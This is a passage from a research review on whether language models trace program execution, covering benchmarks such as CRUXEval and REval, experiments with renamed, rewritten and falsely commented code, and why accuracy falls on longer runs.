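GPT-5.2 could already follow most of the failing programs to the error, but it gave a plausible return value because the prompt seemed to require one. The original prompt specified a literal value as the answer and didn't mention exceptions. When the researchers added a sentence about exceptions and an example, GPT-5.2's score rose to 81%, Nano's to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 98%.

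The new instruction causes some errors. Spiess and colleagues found that, under the fully reworded prompt, GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an exception in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right. If these cases are spread evenly, they explain only a small part of the 23 points it lost on the published items. The causes of the remaining errors are unknown.

Gu and colleagues had already warned that accuracy on CRUXEval may be very sensitive to the prompt. Such sensitivity would make both low and high scores weaker evidence about simulation, because a low score may result from how the model interprets the task and a high score may hold for only one wording.

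### Names

Before these experiments, CRUXEval's `removeprefix` item had already suggested that names matter. The function removes `s` from the start of `prefix`, the opposite of what the names suggest. When `prefix` is 'hymi' and `s` is 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf', it returns 'hymi'. GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', which is the result of removing `prefix` from the start of `s`. Gu and colleagues suggest that the name `prefix` may have misled it.

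GPT-4's answers to the reverse task fit this explanation. Asked for an input that gives 'hymi', it proposed ('p', 'phymi') and ('', 'hymi'), which would both be right if the function removed its first argument from its second. So GPT-4 seems to have misread the function and then correctly predicted both outputs and inputs for the misread version. An error caused by a name is therefore compatible with some kind of simulation. The unusual way of calling the method could also have confused the model, so testing whether the names were the cause would require renaming the parameters to `a` and `b`.

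In a larger test, *CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models the 800 CRUXEval items and 479 items from LiveCodeBench, the benchmark of contest programs, with names replaced by placeholders such as `Var_1`. Accuracy on direct answers fell by 2.4 points on CRUXEval and by 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench. CRUXEval functions are all called `f` already, so renaming removes less information from them than from contest programs, whose names often describe the problem they solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost under 2 points on CRUXEval but 17 on LiveCodeBench, so some of its right answers on contest programs evidently depended on knowing what the function was for. It still got 57% of the renamed contest items right, so the names can't have been its only source of information.

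Spiess and colleagues likewise found mostly small losses from renaming on CRUXEval, though GPT-5.2's was larger. The replacement names were ordinary words from real projects, which could mislead a model, while a placeholder only removes information.

When Orvalho and Kwiatkowska renamed variables to random strings, all seven open models in their study got more programs right on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 gained about a point. But they also describe a contest program, `minPossibleSum`, on which the small code model SemCoder gave the right output with sound reasoning, then failed after they renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`.

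Random names are unlikely to make code easier to follow. A more likely reason for the higher scores on renamed programs is that each program had up to two renamed versions, and the scores are shares of distinct programs for which a model gave a correct prediction. If success on either version counts, the model gets up to two chances at each renamed program but only one at the original. Extra chances also affect the finding that SemCoder solved another 36.5% of the LiveCodeBench programs only after some change to the code. A fairer comparison would ask about each unchanged program as many times as there were altered versions.

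*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) extends the idea from variable names to the programming language's keywords. Open-source code models received a program and formal rules for what each construct means, and had to predict whether the program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. When the researchers swapped or obscured the keywords, accuracy fell sharply. The paper concludes that the models rely more on what they learned about programming languages in training than on the rules they were given. This task is harder than output prediction, and failing it doesn't show that a model can't trace ordinary code, since a person who traces Python fluently might also stumble if `if` and `while` traded places.

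### Rewritten code

Changing a program's structure produces some of the largest drops in score in this literature. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska converted `for` loops to `while` loops, mirrored comparisons (`0 == n % 2` for `n % 2 == 0`) and swapped the branches of `if` statements. They also unrolled loops by moving the last one or two iterations out of the loop and writing them after it. Unrolling lowered GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models lack stable, semantically grounded reasoning.

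After unrolling, all nine models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to the flagships, keep between 24% and 33% of their original scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 each keep 30%, Qwen2.5-Coder 29% and SemCoder 32%. This similarity is odd, because if unrolling confused models, it would probably confuse some much more than others. The scoring may explain it. If only about 30% of the programs contained a loop that the tool could unroll, and the rest counted as failures, every model would lose about 70% of its score even if unrolling had no effect on it. The scores are shares of all the programs in the benchmark, which is consistent with this explanation.

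The results of Spiess and colleagues make it more plausible. Their rewritten programs also included converted loops, and Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 99.2% to 95.8%. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, loop conversion took Gemini 3 from 76.8% to 29.1% on the same benchmark. Other differences between the studies must also matter, since Gemini's scores differ even on the original items. But the fall of 70 points should not count as evidence against simulation until someone reports the scores for the programs that actually changed.

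When Lam and colleagues rewrote only the conditions, replacing simple tests with roundabout equivalents, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Adding code that never runs lowered accuracy by 8 points on CRUXEval and 4 on LiveCodeBench. It is less clear that a model that simulates execution should be immune to this second change, because for every dead branch it has to do the extra work of finding that the condition is never true.

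In another part of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, which doesn't depend on how they counted programs, experts judged whether the explanations accompanying correct LiveCodeBench answers described the run correctly. The experts didn't know which model had written each explanation. The reasoning was flawed in 55% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, half of those from Mistral 7B, 10% of those from Qwen2.5-Coder, and 0.2% of those from each of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The weaker models therefore often give the right output without following the program correctly. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska caution that the newest models may have trained on LiveCodeBench, which could have improved both their answers and their explanations.

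### Wrong programs that resemble right ones

The experiments so far mostly count errors, but the specific wrong answer a model gives can be more revealing, as in the `removeprefix` example. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) examined wrong answers systematically, using programs that language models had written to solve programming problems. They selected incorrect programs that passed some basic checks, such as a tenth of the tests, and called them counterfeits. They then showed models the code without the problem statement and asked for its output.

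A counterfeit often gives the same output as a correct solution on some inputs and a different output on others. Models did much worse on the inputs where the outputs differ. On these inputs, the models other than GPT-4 frequently predicted what a correct program would have returned, sometimes more often than they predicted the counterfeit's actual output. A random tracing error would rarely produce the output of a program the model hasn't seen, so these models must have inferred the intended task from the code and predicted the output that task calls for.

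GPT-4 made this error less often, but its one printed example is instructive. The function checks whether brackets in a text match, and begins with a mistake:

```
if ")" in brackets:
    return False
```

On the input `()`, this incorrect bracket checker should return False at once. GPT-4 wrote that the text does contain a closing bracket, "but only after" the opening one, and so continued past the line that should have returned False. The order of the brackets would matter only in a correct checker. GPT-4 had the right line and the right value, but its result followed the program's purpose instead of its code.

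Models were about as accurate on their own counterfeits as on those of other models. The study therefore found no sign that a model has particular trouble with its own mistakes, even though they were plausible enough for it to generate.

These results cover models from 2023 and early 2024, and the study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on only some of the programs. The design still works well for newer models because it creates items on which simulating the code and following a familiar cue lead to different answers, then checks which answer the model gives.

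### False comments

Lam and colleagues also added text that contradicts the code. They had GPT-4o write generic false statements about what loops, conditions and returns do, kept the ones that were clearly wrong, and inserted them as comments or as `print` statements. In a third version, a comment gave a plausible but incorrect hint about the program's output. None of this changes what the function returns. These are the average changes in accuracy for the 17 models answering directly, in percentage points:

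| Added text | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hint about the output | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Telling the models to ignore comments didn't help when they answered directly. GPT-4o scored 45.7% on LiveCodeBench with false comments in the code, and 45.9% when it was also told to ignore them.

These changes lower accuracy substantially, but models still get most of the answers they got right before. GPT-4o's accuracy on CRUXEval fell from 71% to 61% with false comments throughout the code. If GPT-4o had relied mainly on descriptions of the program, false ones should have lowered its accuracy more.

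False hints and print statements lowered the models' scores less when the models reasoned in writing first. With false hints, scores fell by 20% of their original value in direct answers and by 6% with a chain of thought. With false print statements, they fell by 24% and 20%, respectively. The improvement may have been smaller for print statements because the models tended to include the printed messages in their traces. Print statements do execute, so a model that traces the code line by line has a reason to write down their messages.

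Three dedicated reasoning models scored above 93% on the unaltered items and mostly kept their accuracy, with the exception of OpenAI's o3-mini. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got every unaltered LiveCodeBench item right but lost 28 points when a false hint was added. More reasoning made it more vulnerable, since it lost 20 points at low effort. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 1 point on the same items, so the effect of false hints varies among reasoning models.

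Alibaba's QwQ-32B first computed the correct output. When it then came to the hint in the comment, it went back over its result and traced the program again and again until its reasoning broke down into thousands of repetitions of "Hmm". This happened on 4 of 479 items. QwQ had already traced the program correctly, so the comment affected its choice of answer rather than its ability to trace. The same may be true of o3-mini, which could evidently predict all of these outputs when no hint was present. When a model answers directly, there is no written reasoning to show whether the comment replaced the computation or overruled its result.

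On input prediction, however, false comments slightly raised accuracy, by an average of 4% of the original score for direct answers. Lam and colleagues attribute this to the large number of valid inputs. A false comment can lead a model to skip a difficult part of the code and choose an input for which that part does not matter. They document a case in which a model used a misleading message as a shortcut in this way.

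A model can pass an input-prediction item by relying on a false comment. For example, one function in CRUXEval's pool strips a speaker's name from the front of a text. Suppose someone adds a comment claiming that the function's loop never changes the text. A model that relies on this comment will give the desired output as the input text, along with an arbitrary name. The text probably doesn't start with that name, so the loop does nothing and the answer is correct.

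## Why accuracy falls on longer executions

A Python interpreter is as reliable on the thousandth iteration of a loop as on the first. Language models usually do worse on long runs than on short ones, as would a person who traces code by hand and occasionally makes a mistake. The decline alone doesn't show that a model is simulating execution, because accuracy can also fall with length in a model that doesn't trace the code at all. Even a model that traces well can fail on a long run because the numbers got too big.

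### One program, two inputs

Chen, Bucur and colleagues varied the length of the run while keeping the program the same. Each of the 400 cases in their benchmark pairs a program with two inputs, one of which makes it run for more steps. The cases use 371 Python and C++ programs. Solutions to hard LiveCodeBench problems make up 318 of the cases, and the rest come from other programming contests, textbook algorithms and one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs.

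A model answers four questions about each case in separate sessions, without running any code. Two are about the program's output, one for the shorter run and one for the longer run. The other two are about the values of a few variables at two points in the longer run, partway through a loop and just after it ends.

One of the cases, `abc310_e`, is a contest program that reads a string of 0s and 1s. It considers every stretch of consecutive characters and combines the digits of each stretch from left to right with NAND, an operation that gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. The output is the number of stretches with the value 1. To find it, the program goes through the string once, counting the stretches that end at the current character and have the value 0 (`cnt0`) or 1 (`cnt1`). All the counts start at zero. In condensed form, the loop is:

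```
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        cnt0, cnt1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        cnt0, cnt1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += cnt1
```

The shorter input is 00110, which takes five iterations:

| Character read | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. The longer input, 01 repeated 501 times, takes 1,002 iterations and gives 251,502. The mid-loop question is about the state after 501 iterations, when `ans` is 63,250 and `cnt1` is 500. After the loop, `ans` is 251,502 and `cnt1` is 2.

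Chen and colleagues tested four models, three of them both with and without reasoning. These are the percentages of correct answers among completed responses:

| Model | Reasoning | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside loop | State after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
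| Qwen3.8 27B | on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When they reasoned first, all four models lost accuracy on the longer run, with drops ranging from 16 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 38 for Qwen. The NetworkX routine was too hard for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning on answered 6 of the 120 questions about it correctly, and no other combination of model and setting got any right.

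Because each program appears with both inputs, a model's answers on the shorter and longer runs can be compared directly. In 2,397 pairs of answers about Python programs, a model was right only on the shorter run 528 times and only on the longer run 147 times. Accuracy falls by an average of 15.9 percentage points on the longer run, with a 95% interval of 12.1 to 20.1.

With reasoning on, models lose a right answer on the longer run 339 times and gain one 26 times. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 189 losses and 121 gains for the three settings with reasoning off, so a model that answers directly gains a right answer about two-thirds as often as it loses one. These gains are hard to explain by tracing, because a model that traces the code should rarely fail on five steps and then succeed on a thousand. A model that succeeds when the output happens to be easy to guess would switch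 in both directions. Some of the switching is probably chance, because the researchers collected only one answer to each question.

Qwen's results with reasoning off also suggest guessing. It predicts about one output in eight correctly on both short and long runs, yet it answered none of the 800 state questions correctly. Many contest programs print something short, such as "Yes" or a small number, but a model is unlikely to guess the exact values of several variables in the middle of a loop.

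The two state questions also let us compare executions of different lengths, with the same input and requested variables. In `abc310_e`, the state after the loop comes twice as late in the run as the one inside it. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM and Qwen score only 2 or 3 points lower on the later state, though DeepSeek scores 13 points lower. The questions differ in more than length, because the one about the middle of the loop requires the model to stop at exactly the right iteration. Stopping one iteration too late in `abc310_e` gives 63,252 instead of 63,250.

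### Comparing long runs with longer ones

If length itself causes errors, the longest of the long runs should be the hardest. Chen and colleagues tested this on 8,721 answers about Python programs, using a regression that adjusted for question type, the collection the program came from, the model setting and the largest amount of data the program held at any moment. Doubling the number of interpreter instructions multiplied the odds of a wrong answer (the ratio of wrong answers to right ones) by an estimated 1.05, with a 95% interval of 0.99 to 1.11. Because the interval includes 1, this is not clear evidence that longer runs have higher odds of error.

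The regression doesn't contradict the drop from 93% to 77%. It adjusts for the type of question, which removes the average difference between the shorter and longer inputs, so it mostly compares long runs with other long runs and short runs with other short ones.

The estimate also depends on the other variables in the regression. When Chen and colleagues added the amount of data held, summed over the whole run, the factor for trace length rose to 1.21, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.42. A longer run almost always has a larger sum, so the regression can't separate the two effects cleanly. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They also found no consistent sign that programs with more branches in their code are harder.

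Spiess and colleagues found a clearer decline on CRUXEval, where they counted the decisions in each run. Their figures are averages over fourteen models:

| Decisions in the run | Accuracy | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 58.5% | 462 |
| 2–3 | 55.5% | 208 |
| 4 | 47.5% | 104 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 116 |
| 6–7 | 48.1% | 134 |
| 8–10 | 48.5% | 127 |
| 11–15 | 48.4% | 130 |
| 16–27 | 44.8% | 102 |
| 28–613 | 33.7% | 75 |

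Accuracy drops by about 11 points between one decision and four, then hardly changes until the runs get very long. The rows also contain different programs, although the same program can appear in several rows with different inputs. The functions with four or five decisions may therefore be harder than those with ten. Overall, the link between decisions and errors is weak, with a rank correlation of −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1.

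Gemini 3 Pro was the only model with a correlation in the opposite direction (0.27), so the runs it got wrong tended to have fewer decisions than those it got right. It answers over 99% of the questions correctly, so this result rests on a few dozen errors, and in the main experiment it made errors on only about 19 of the 684 functions. Its remaining errors on CRUXEval apparently have little to do with length. Obscure string methods are a plausible cause.

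### Errors that add up

The most familiar explanation for a decline is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never recovers from an error, it gets a run of *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of getting 100 steps right is about 37%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the formula for the longest run a model can complete with a given success rate *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. A model that is right on 99% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore make a large difference on long runs, which may be why models with nearly equal scores on CRUXEval can differ a lot on harder tests.

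To get 77% of runs right at 1,002 steps each, a model needs a *p* of 0.77^(1/1002), or about 99.974%, which allows roughly one error in 3,800 steps. Some models seem to be reliable enough. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned each word a whole number between −99 and 99, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning on got the sum right at least 80% of the time with 2,176 words. If it added the numbers one at a time, its accuracy was about 99.99% per step.

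However, the formula does poorly on short and long runs together. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's 93% on the shorter runs came from runs of five steps, like the one in `abc310_e`. Its accuracy per step would then be 98.6%, and it would complete 1,002 steps correctly about once in two million attempts. Under the formula, accuracy would fall from 93% to 77% if the longer runs had only 3.6 times as many steps as the shorter ones. The scores of the other three models with reasoning on give similar ratios, between 3.2 and 4.1. In `abc310_e` the actual ratio is 200. If ratios like this are common among the benchmark's many other programs, these models do far better on long runs than a constant rate of slips allows.

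The regression also suggests that errors increase less with run length than the formula predicts. If a model has accuracy *a* on runs of some length, the formula gives *a*² on runs twice as long. The odds of an error then rise from (1 − *a*)/*a* to (1 − *a*²)/*a*², a factor of 1 + 1/*a*, which is at least 2 because *a* is at most 1. Chen and colleagues estimated factors of 1.05 and 1.21.

So interpreter instructions can't all carry the same risk of error in every program. Errors may still accumulate in a less uniform way. If a model rarely makes errors on most programs but often makes them on a few, its average accuracy falls quickly at first as executions get longer and then levels off, because it soon gets nearly all of the error-prone programs wrong but still gets most of the others right. Accuracy in the table of decision counts follows roughly this pattern. Interpreter instructions may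 also be a poor measure of the model's own steps, since a model might treat an entire line or loop as one step.

The probability *p* can change even within a single task. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave models one word at a time and had them state the running sum after each. Answering directly, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first word. But within 15 words, even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had kept every sum correct in fewer than half of its runs. Later additions were less accurate even when the researchers graded each one relative to the previous sum, whether or not that sum was correct.

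Part of the reason is that the models' own mistakes stayed in their context. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with wrong ones, later additions got worse. With correct answers instead, the largest models were still nearly perfect after 100 words. Sinha and colleagues call this "self-conditioning" and suggest that a network trained to continue text tends to continue a text full of errors with more errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't show the effect. For a model that does, accuracy should fall faster than *pⁿ*, which makes the slow declines on real programs more surprising.

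Models also become less reliable at simple steps in other tasks when the sequence is long. *LEAD* (2026) reports this for algorithms and puzzles in which each step is easy, and finds that models carry out long procedures more reliably when the steps are isolated from one another.

### Too few layers

When a model answers directly, it may fail on a long execution without making an error at any step, because the execution requires more sequential steps than its layers can perform. Open models typically have between a few dozen and about a hundred layers, so one that advances the program by one step per layer could handle the string 00110 but not a string of 1,002 characters. Its accuracy should stay high up to a certain length and then drop sharply to chance, and the drop should occur at longer lengths in models with more layers.

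A model can use its layers more cleverly than this, but any use of them has limits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compare transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and checks the count against a fixed threshold. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. They prove that circuits of constant depth, with more gates for longer texts, can do everything a transformer does in one pass, provided that the precision of the numbers inside the transformer grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

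The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰, which includes adding up a list of numbers of any length. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) describes a simple task that is probably outside this class. Someone repeatedly swaps five balls, and the task is to say where ball 5 ends up. No constant-depth circuit of reasonable size can do this for every sequence of swaps, unless two classes of problems that most theorists believe are different are the same.

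A program contains this task if it has just five variables and a loop that repeatedly swaps whichever two the input specifies. If the conjecture is right, no standard transformer can predict the output of every such run when it answers directly. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) determines exactly which tasks of this kind one idealised type of transformer can solve, and argues that properly understanding much real source code requires more than current models can do.

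We can infer less about a particular benchmark from these theorems than it may seem. As Merrill and Sabharwal point out, the limits apply only when the input is long enough, and the proofs don't establish whether this means a hundred swaps or a hundred million. The theorems are also mostly about exact solutions, so a model could still be right on most inputs. And they don't apply to a model that reads back its own output, which is why using a chain of thought can avoid these limits.

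Liu, Ash and colleagues show that a few layers can simulate many steps. Each round merges neighbouring steps in pairs, which halves the number left, so 1,002 steps take ten rounds (2¹⁰ is 1,024). For any process with a finite number of states, the number of layers needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed number of layers is enough to simulate any process built from counters and resettable memories, however long the run. The result doesn't cover processes that contain something like the five-ball shuffle. The researchers also trained small transformers, with 1 to 16 layers, to follow 19 different processes for 100 steps. For every process, the best of twenty training runs got over 99% of the states right, including for the five-ball shuffle, where the logarithmic method is enough.

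A model may not have learned a shallow solution even when one exists. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer can do it in one pass at any length. Yet when Sinha and colleagues required direct answers in their word-sum task, even the 2025 models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, couldn't reliably add up more than about six numbers. When the models had to multiply small matrices instead, they failed with just two matrices.

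With such low limits, a model that answered directly by stepping through the code should get almost all long runs wrong. But with reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol still predicted 33% of the outputs correctly on the longer runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro predicted 14.5%. The small number of layers can explain why these scores are low, but getting this many right would take shortcuts, lucky guesses or, in GPT-5.6 Sol's case, some reasoning that its minimal setting still allowed.

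### What else grows with the run

A longer run usually comes with bigger numbers. When `abc310_e` processes 00110, nothing it stores exceeds 9. On the longer input, `ans` reaches six digits, and near the end the program adds about a thousand to it in every other iteration. A model could keep its place in the loop and still fail because it can't add large numbers reliably.

A longer execution may also require a longer answer. The list-copying loop in CRUXEval's Listing 2 appends one item per iteration, so each extra iteration adds a number the model must write correctly. Longer inputs are also harder to read, particularly a run of 1,002 characters with no distinctive features to help the model keep its place. A longer run may also reach branches of the code that a shorter one never enters. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often their two inputs take the program through the same branches.

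Models that reason in writing also write more on longer executions, and some responses may end before the model reaches an answer. Chen and colleagues had no record of why responses stopped, but they counted how many broke the required answer format. With reasoning on, Qwen broke it in 429 of 1,598 responses and GLM in 396 of 1,600, compared with 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave credit for right answers in the wrong format, so formatting errors alone lowered scores little. But if many of the malformed responses were unfinished, some of the decline for Qwen and GLM is unrelated to tracking a program's state. Unfinished responses can't explain much of the decline for GPT-5.6 Sol, which rarely broke the format.

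Comparisons between programs are also hard to interpret because complicated code tends to be complicated in several ways at once. In *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025) sorted programs by nine measures, such as nested loops, calls to outside libraries and the number of variables, but not the length of the run. The average output-prediction score of ten models was 36 points lower on the more complex group, which consists of code from real projects. If such programs also run for longer, researchers who measured only trace length could mistake the effect of complexity for an effect of length.

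If this explanation is right, accuracy should depend on the size of the numbers or the answer rather than the number of steps. An experimenter could check this by having `abc310_e` keep only the last digit of every count after each iteration. The longer run would still take 1,002 iterations, but no stored number would exceed 9. If the model was failing at arithmetic, most of the decline in accuracy should disappear.

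### Cues that fail on unusual runs

A model that relies on cues can also do worse on long runs, because a cue may fit short runs better. For example, repeating the input may be right if a loop never executes, but is less likely to be right as the loop does more work. About half of the CRUXEval runs involve at most one decision, so a model that never traces the code could use cues like this and still show the high accuracy in the first row of the decision table and part of the decline after it.

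Exact shortcuts can also fail. For example, the final position of a switch depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even, but a network can use this shortcut only if it correctly classifies the count as odd or even. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of 100 characters in which each 1 flips the switch. About half of the characters were 1s, so many training strings had around 50 ones and hardly any had 20 or 80. The transformer's accuracy fell on strings with unusual counts and on strings longer than those in training.

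If a model updated the switch after every character, the total number of 1s wouldn't affect its accuracy. Recurrent networks, which do process the characters one after another, stayed perfect on the same tests. The transformer fails on long strings because it depends on that total, which the program itself never computes, though the failures look like errors in tracking the switch. It should also fail on strings of the same length as those in training if almost all the characters are 1s, because length affects this kind of shortcut only to the extent that it makes a run unlike the training data.

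### 1,002 iterations in one line

The longer run of `abc310_e` has an extremely regular input, and one can find its output without tracing every character by treating each 01 as a single step. Let *t* be the sum of `cnt0` and `cnt1` before the pair. Reading the 0 sets `cnt0` to 1 and `cnt1` to *t*, and adds *t* to `ans`. Reading the 1 then sets `cnt0` to *t* and `cnt1` to 2, and adds 2 to `ans`. So each pair adds *t* + 2 to `ans`.

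The sum *t* is simply the number of characters read so far, because one stretch ending at the current character starts at each position up to it. Before the *j*th pair it is 2(*j* − 1), so the *j*th pair adds 2*j* to `ans`. After *k* pairs the total is

2(1 + 2 + … + *k*) = *k*(*k* + 1).

One pair gives 2 and two pairs give 6, which matches the loop's output. For *k* = 501, the output is 501 × 502 = 251,502.

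The same reasoning works for the question about the middle of the loop. The first 500 characters are 250 pairs, so `ans` is 250 × 251 = 62,750, and the next 0 adds 500 to make 63,250. A model with this formula can therefore answer every question about the longer run correctly with a few lines of algebra. In one respect the longer input is easier than the shorter one, because 00110 has no repeating pattern and the model has little choice but to step through it.

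Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models may use such formulas, and they ran a small pilot to test whether knowing a rule of this kind helps. They picked twelve difficult programs with long runs and gave GPT-5.6 Sol a true statement about each, such as a rule relating one state to the next. The model got 24 of 36 answers right without the statements and 26 with them. When it also had to give a written justification, it got 24 right both with and without the statements.

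In some of the justifications, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error, misread the input or miscopied a value. Finding a rule was apparently not the main difficulty on these programs. Either the model had already found one or it couldn't apply it accurately. The pilot used only twelve programs, so rules could still help more on others.

### What a decline or its absence can establish

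A drop in accuracy on longer executions doesn't establish that a model simulates execution, because accumulating slips, too few layers, larger numbers and cues that stop working all lead to one. It isn't evidence against simulation either, since an imperfect simulator should do worse on longer runs. A drop does count against a method that is equally reliable at every length. But it doesn't rule out a formula, because formulas also get harder to apply as the numbers grow, just as 501 × 502 is harder to work out than 2 × 3.

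The steepness of the decline is more informative than the decline itself. If a constant rate of errors per step fully explains the decline, the odds of a wrong answer must at least double when the execution length doubles. If the model carries out one step per layer, accuracy should drop sharply at a length that depends on the number of layers. The declines on CRUXEval and on contest programs fit neither pattern well, but both are averages over many programs, and averaging can make sharp drops in individual programs look gradual.

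Steady accuracy on longer executions can be stronger evidence than a decline, at least when the model answers directly. Suppose a model with 100 layers correctly predicts the outputs of many new 1,000-step runs without writing anything first, and the outputs are too varied to guess. The model can't have processed one step per layer, so it must have merged or skipped steps, as some of the transformers that Li and colleagues trained did.

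If a model that reasons in writing stays about as accurate on longer executions, it may be tracing every step or using a formula. A model that traces each step with 99.99% accuracy loses less than 10 points over 1,000 steps, and a model with a formula may lose nothing. The length of the text could help distinguish them, because a full trace of 1,002 iterations takes thousands of tokens, while the algebra above takes perhaps a hundred. Chen and colleagues had no token counts for their main experiment. For future benchmarks, they recommend repeating the same work more times without changing the branches the program takes, and separately varying the amount of data, the point of the question and the format of the answer.

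One could also keep the length fixed and vary how regular the run is. If the last character of the 1,002-character string is a 0 instead of a 1, the program still runs for 1,002 iterations, but the final one adds 1,001 to `ans` instead of 2, and the output is 252,501. A model that applies *k*(*k* + 1) without checking the end of the string will answer 251,502. The formula doesn't work on random strings of the same length, although a model could still merge steps. A model that traces every iteration should do about as well on random strings as on regular ones, provided the numbers are of similar size. If a model succeeds only on the regular ones, its score on the longer run came from spotting the pattern.

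## Whether models that get the output right also know the intermediate states

Researchers can also ask a model about the middle of a run. For Listing 2, the list-copying loop, on the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], they might ask what the list contains after two iterations. A model that predicts the output by working through the intermediate lists should usually be able to answer [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3]. Its answers about different points in the run should also be consistent with each other and with its predicted output.

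### How a wrong state can give a right output

Suppose a model follows the loop in Listing 2 but misreads the list twice. It appends 6 instead of 3 in the second iteration and 3 instead of 6 in the fourth, so it ends with the wrong list. Its output may still be correct, depending on what the function returns.

| Last line of the function | True output | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| `return nums` | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6] | [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 6, 6, 3] |
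| `return sum(nums)` | 34 | 34 |
| `return max(nums)` | 6 | 6 |
| `return len(nums)` | 9 | 9 |

The two errors cancel in the sum and don't affect the maximum, and the length doesn't depend on the items. In all three cases the model simulates the run badly but still gets the output right.

A model that gives the right output but a wrong intermediate value may have made a harmless mistake, or it may never have used that value. A harmless mistake is less plausible when the output is detailed, because an error rarely leaves a list of nine numbers correct, while many errors leave a True or False result unchanged. Short outputs stop a model from using its own answer as a written trace, but they also let more wrong states go unnoticed.

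### REval's four questions

The first systematic test of this kind was REval, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*. It uses programs from HumanEval and from ClassEval, a collection of hand-written Python classes, and asks four questions about a run:

1. Does the program execute a particular line?
2. What are the value and type of a particular variable after that line?
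3. Which line does the program execute next?
4. What is the output?

One program in REval finds the largest prime factor of a number by trying every candidate from 2 up to the number itself. When it finds a prime factor, it executes `largest = max(largest, j)`. The task is to predict which line runs next when the input is 15. The prime factors, 3 and 5, are both less than 15, so there are still candidates to try and the program goes back to the top of the loop. Only GPT-4-Turbo predicted this. GPT-3.5-Turbo and CodeLlama 34B predicted `return largest`, the next line on the page.

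The output of this program is much easier to predict. According to its description, it returns the largest prime factor, so anyone who can factor 15 will answer 5 without looking at the loop.

Chen, Li and colleagues tested 15 models from 2023 and early 2024, which answered directly. On average, the models correctly answered 61.0% of the questions about whether a line runs, where random guessing would score 50%. They correctly answered 35.6% of the questions about variables, 19.4% of those about which line runs next, and 61.8% of those about the output. GPT-4-Turbo, the best of them, scored 88.4%, 71.4%, 57.7% and 82.6%, in the same order.

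These averages already imply many right outputs with wrong answers about the run. If GPT-4-Turbo is right on 83% of outputs but only 58% of next lines, at least 25% of its answers must combine a right output with a wrong next line. (This is approximate, because REval averages outputs over runs and next lines over individual questions.)

With a chain of thought, CodeLlama 7B's accuracy rose from 25% to 33% on variables and from 11% to 21% on next lines, but fell from 63% to 56% on outputs. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that a mistake in the written reasoning can make the final answer wrong. If so, the model probably gave many of its direct answers without tracing, since they were more accurate than those it gave after trying to trace.

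### A score for consistency

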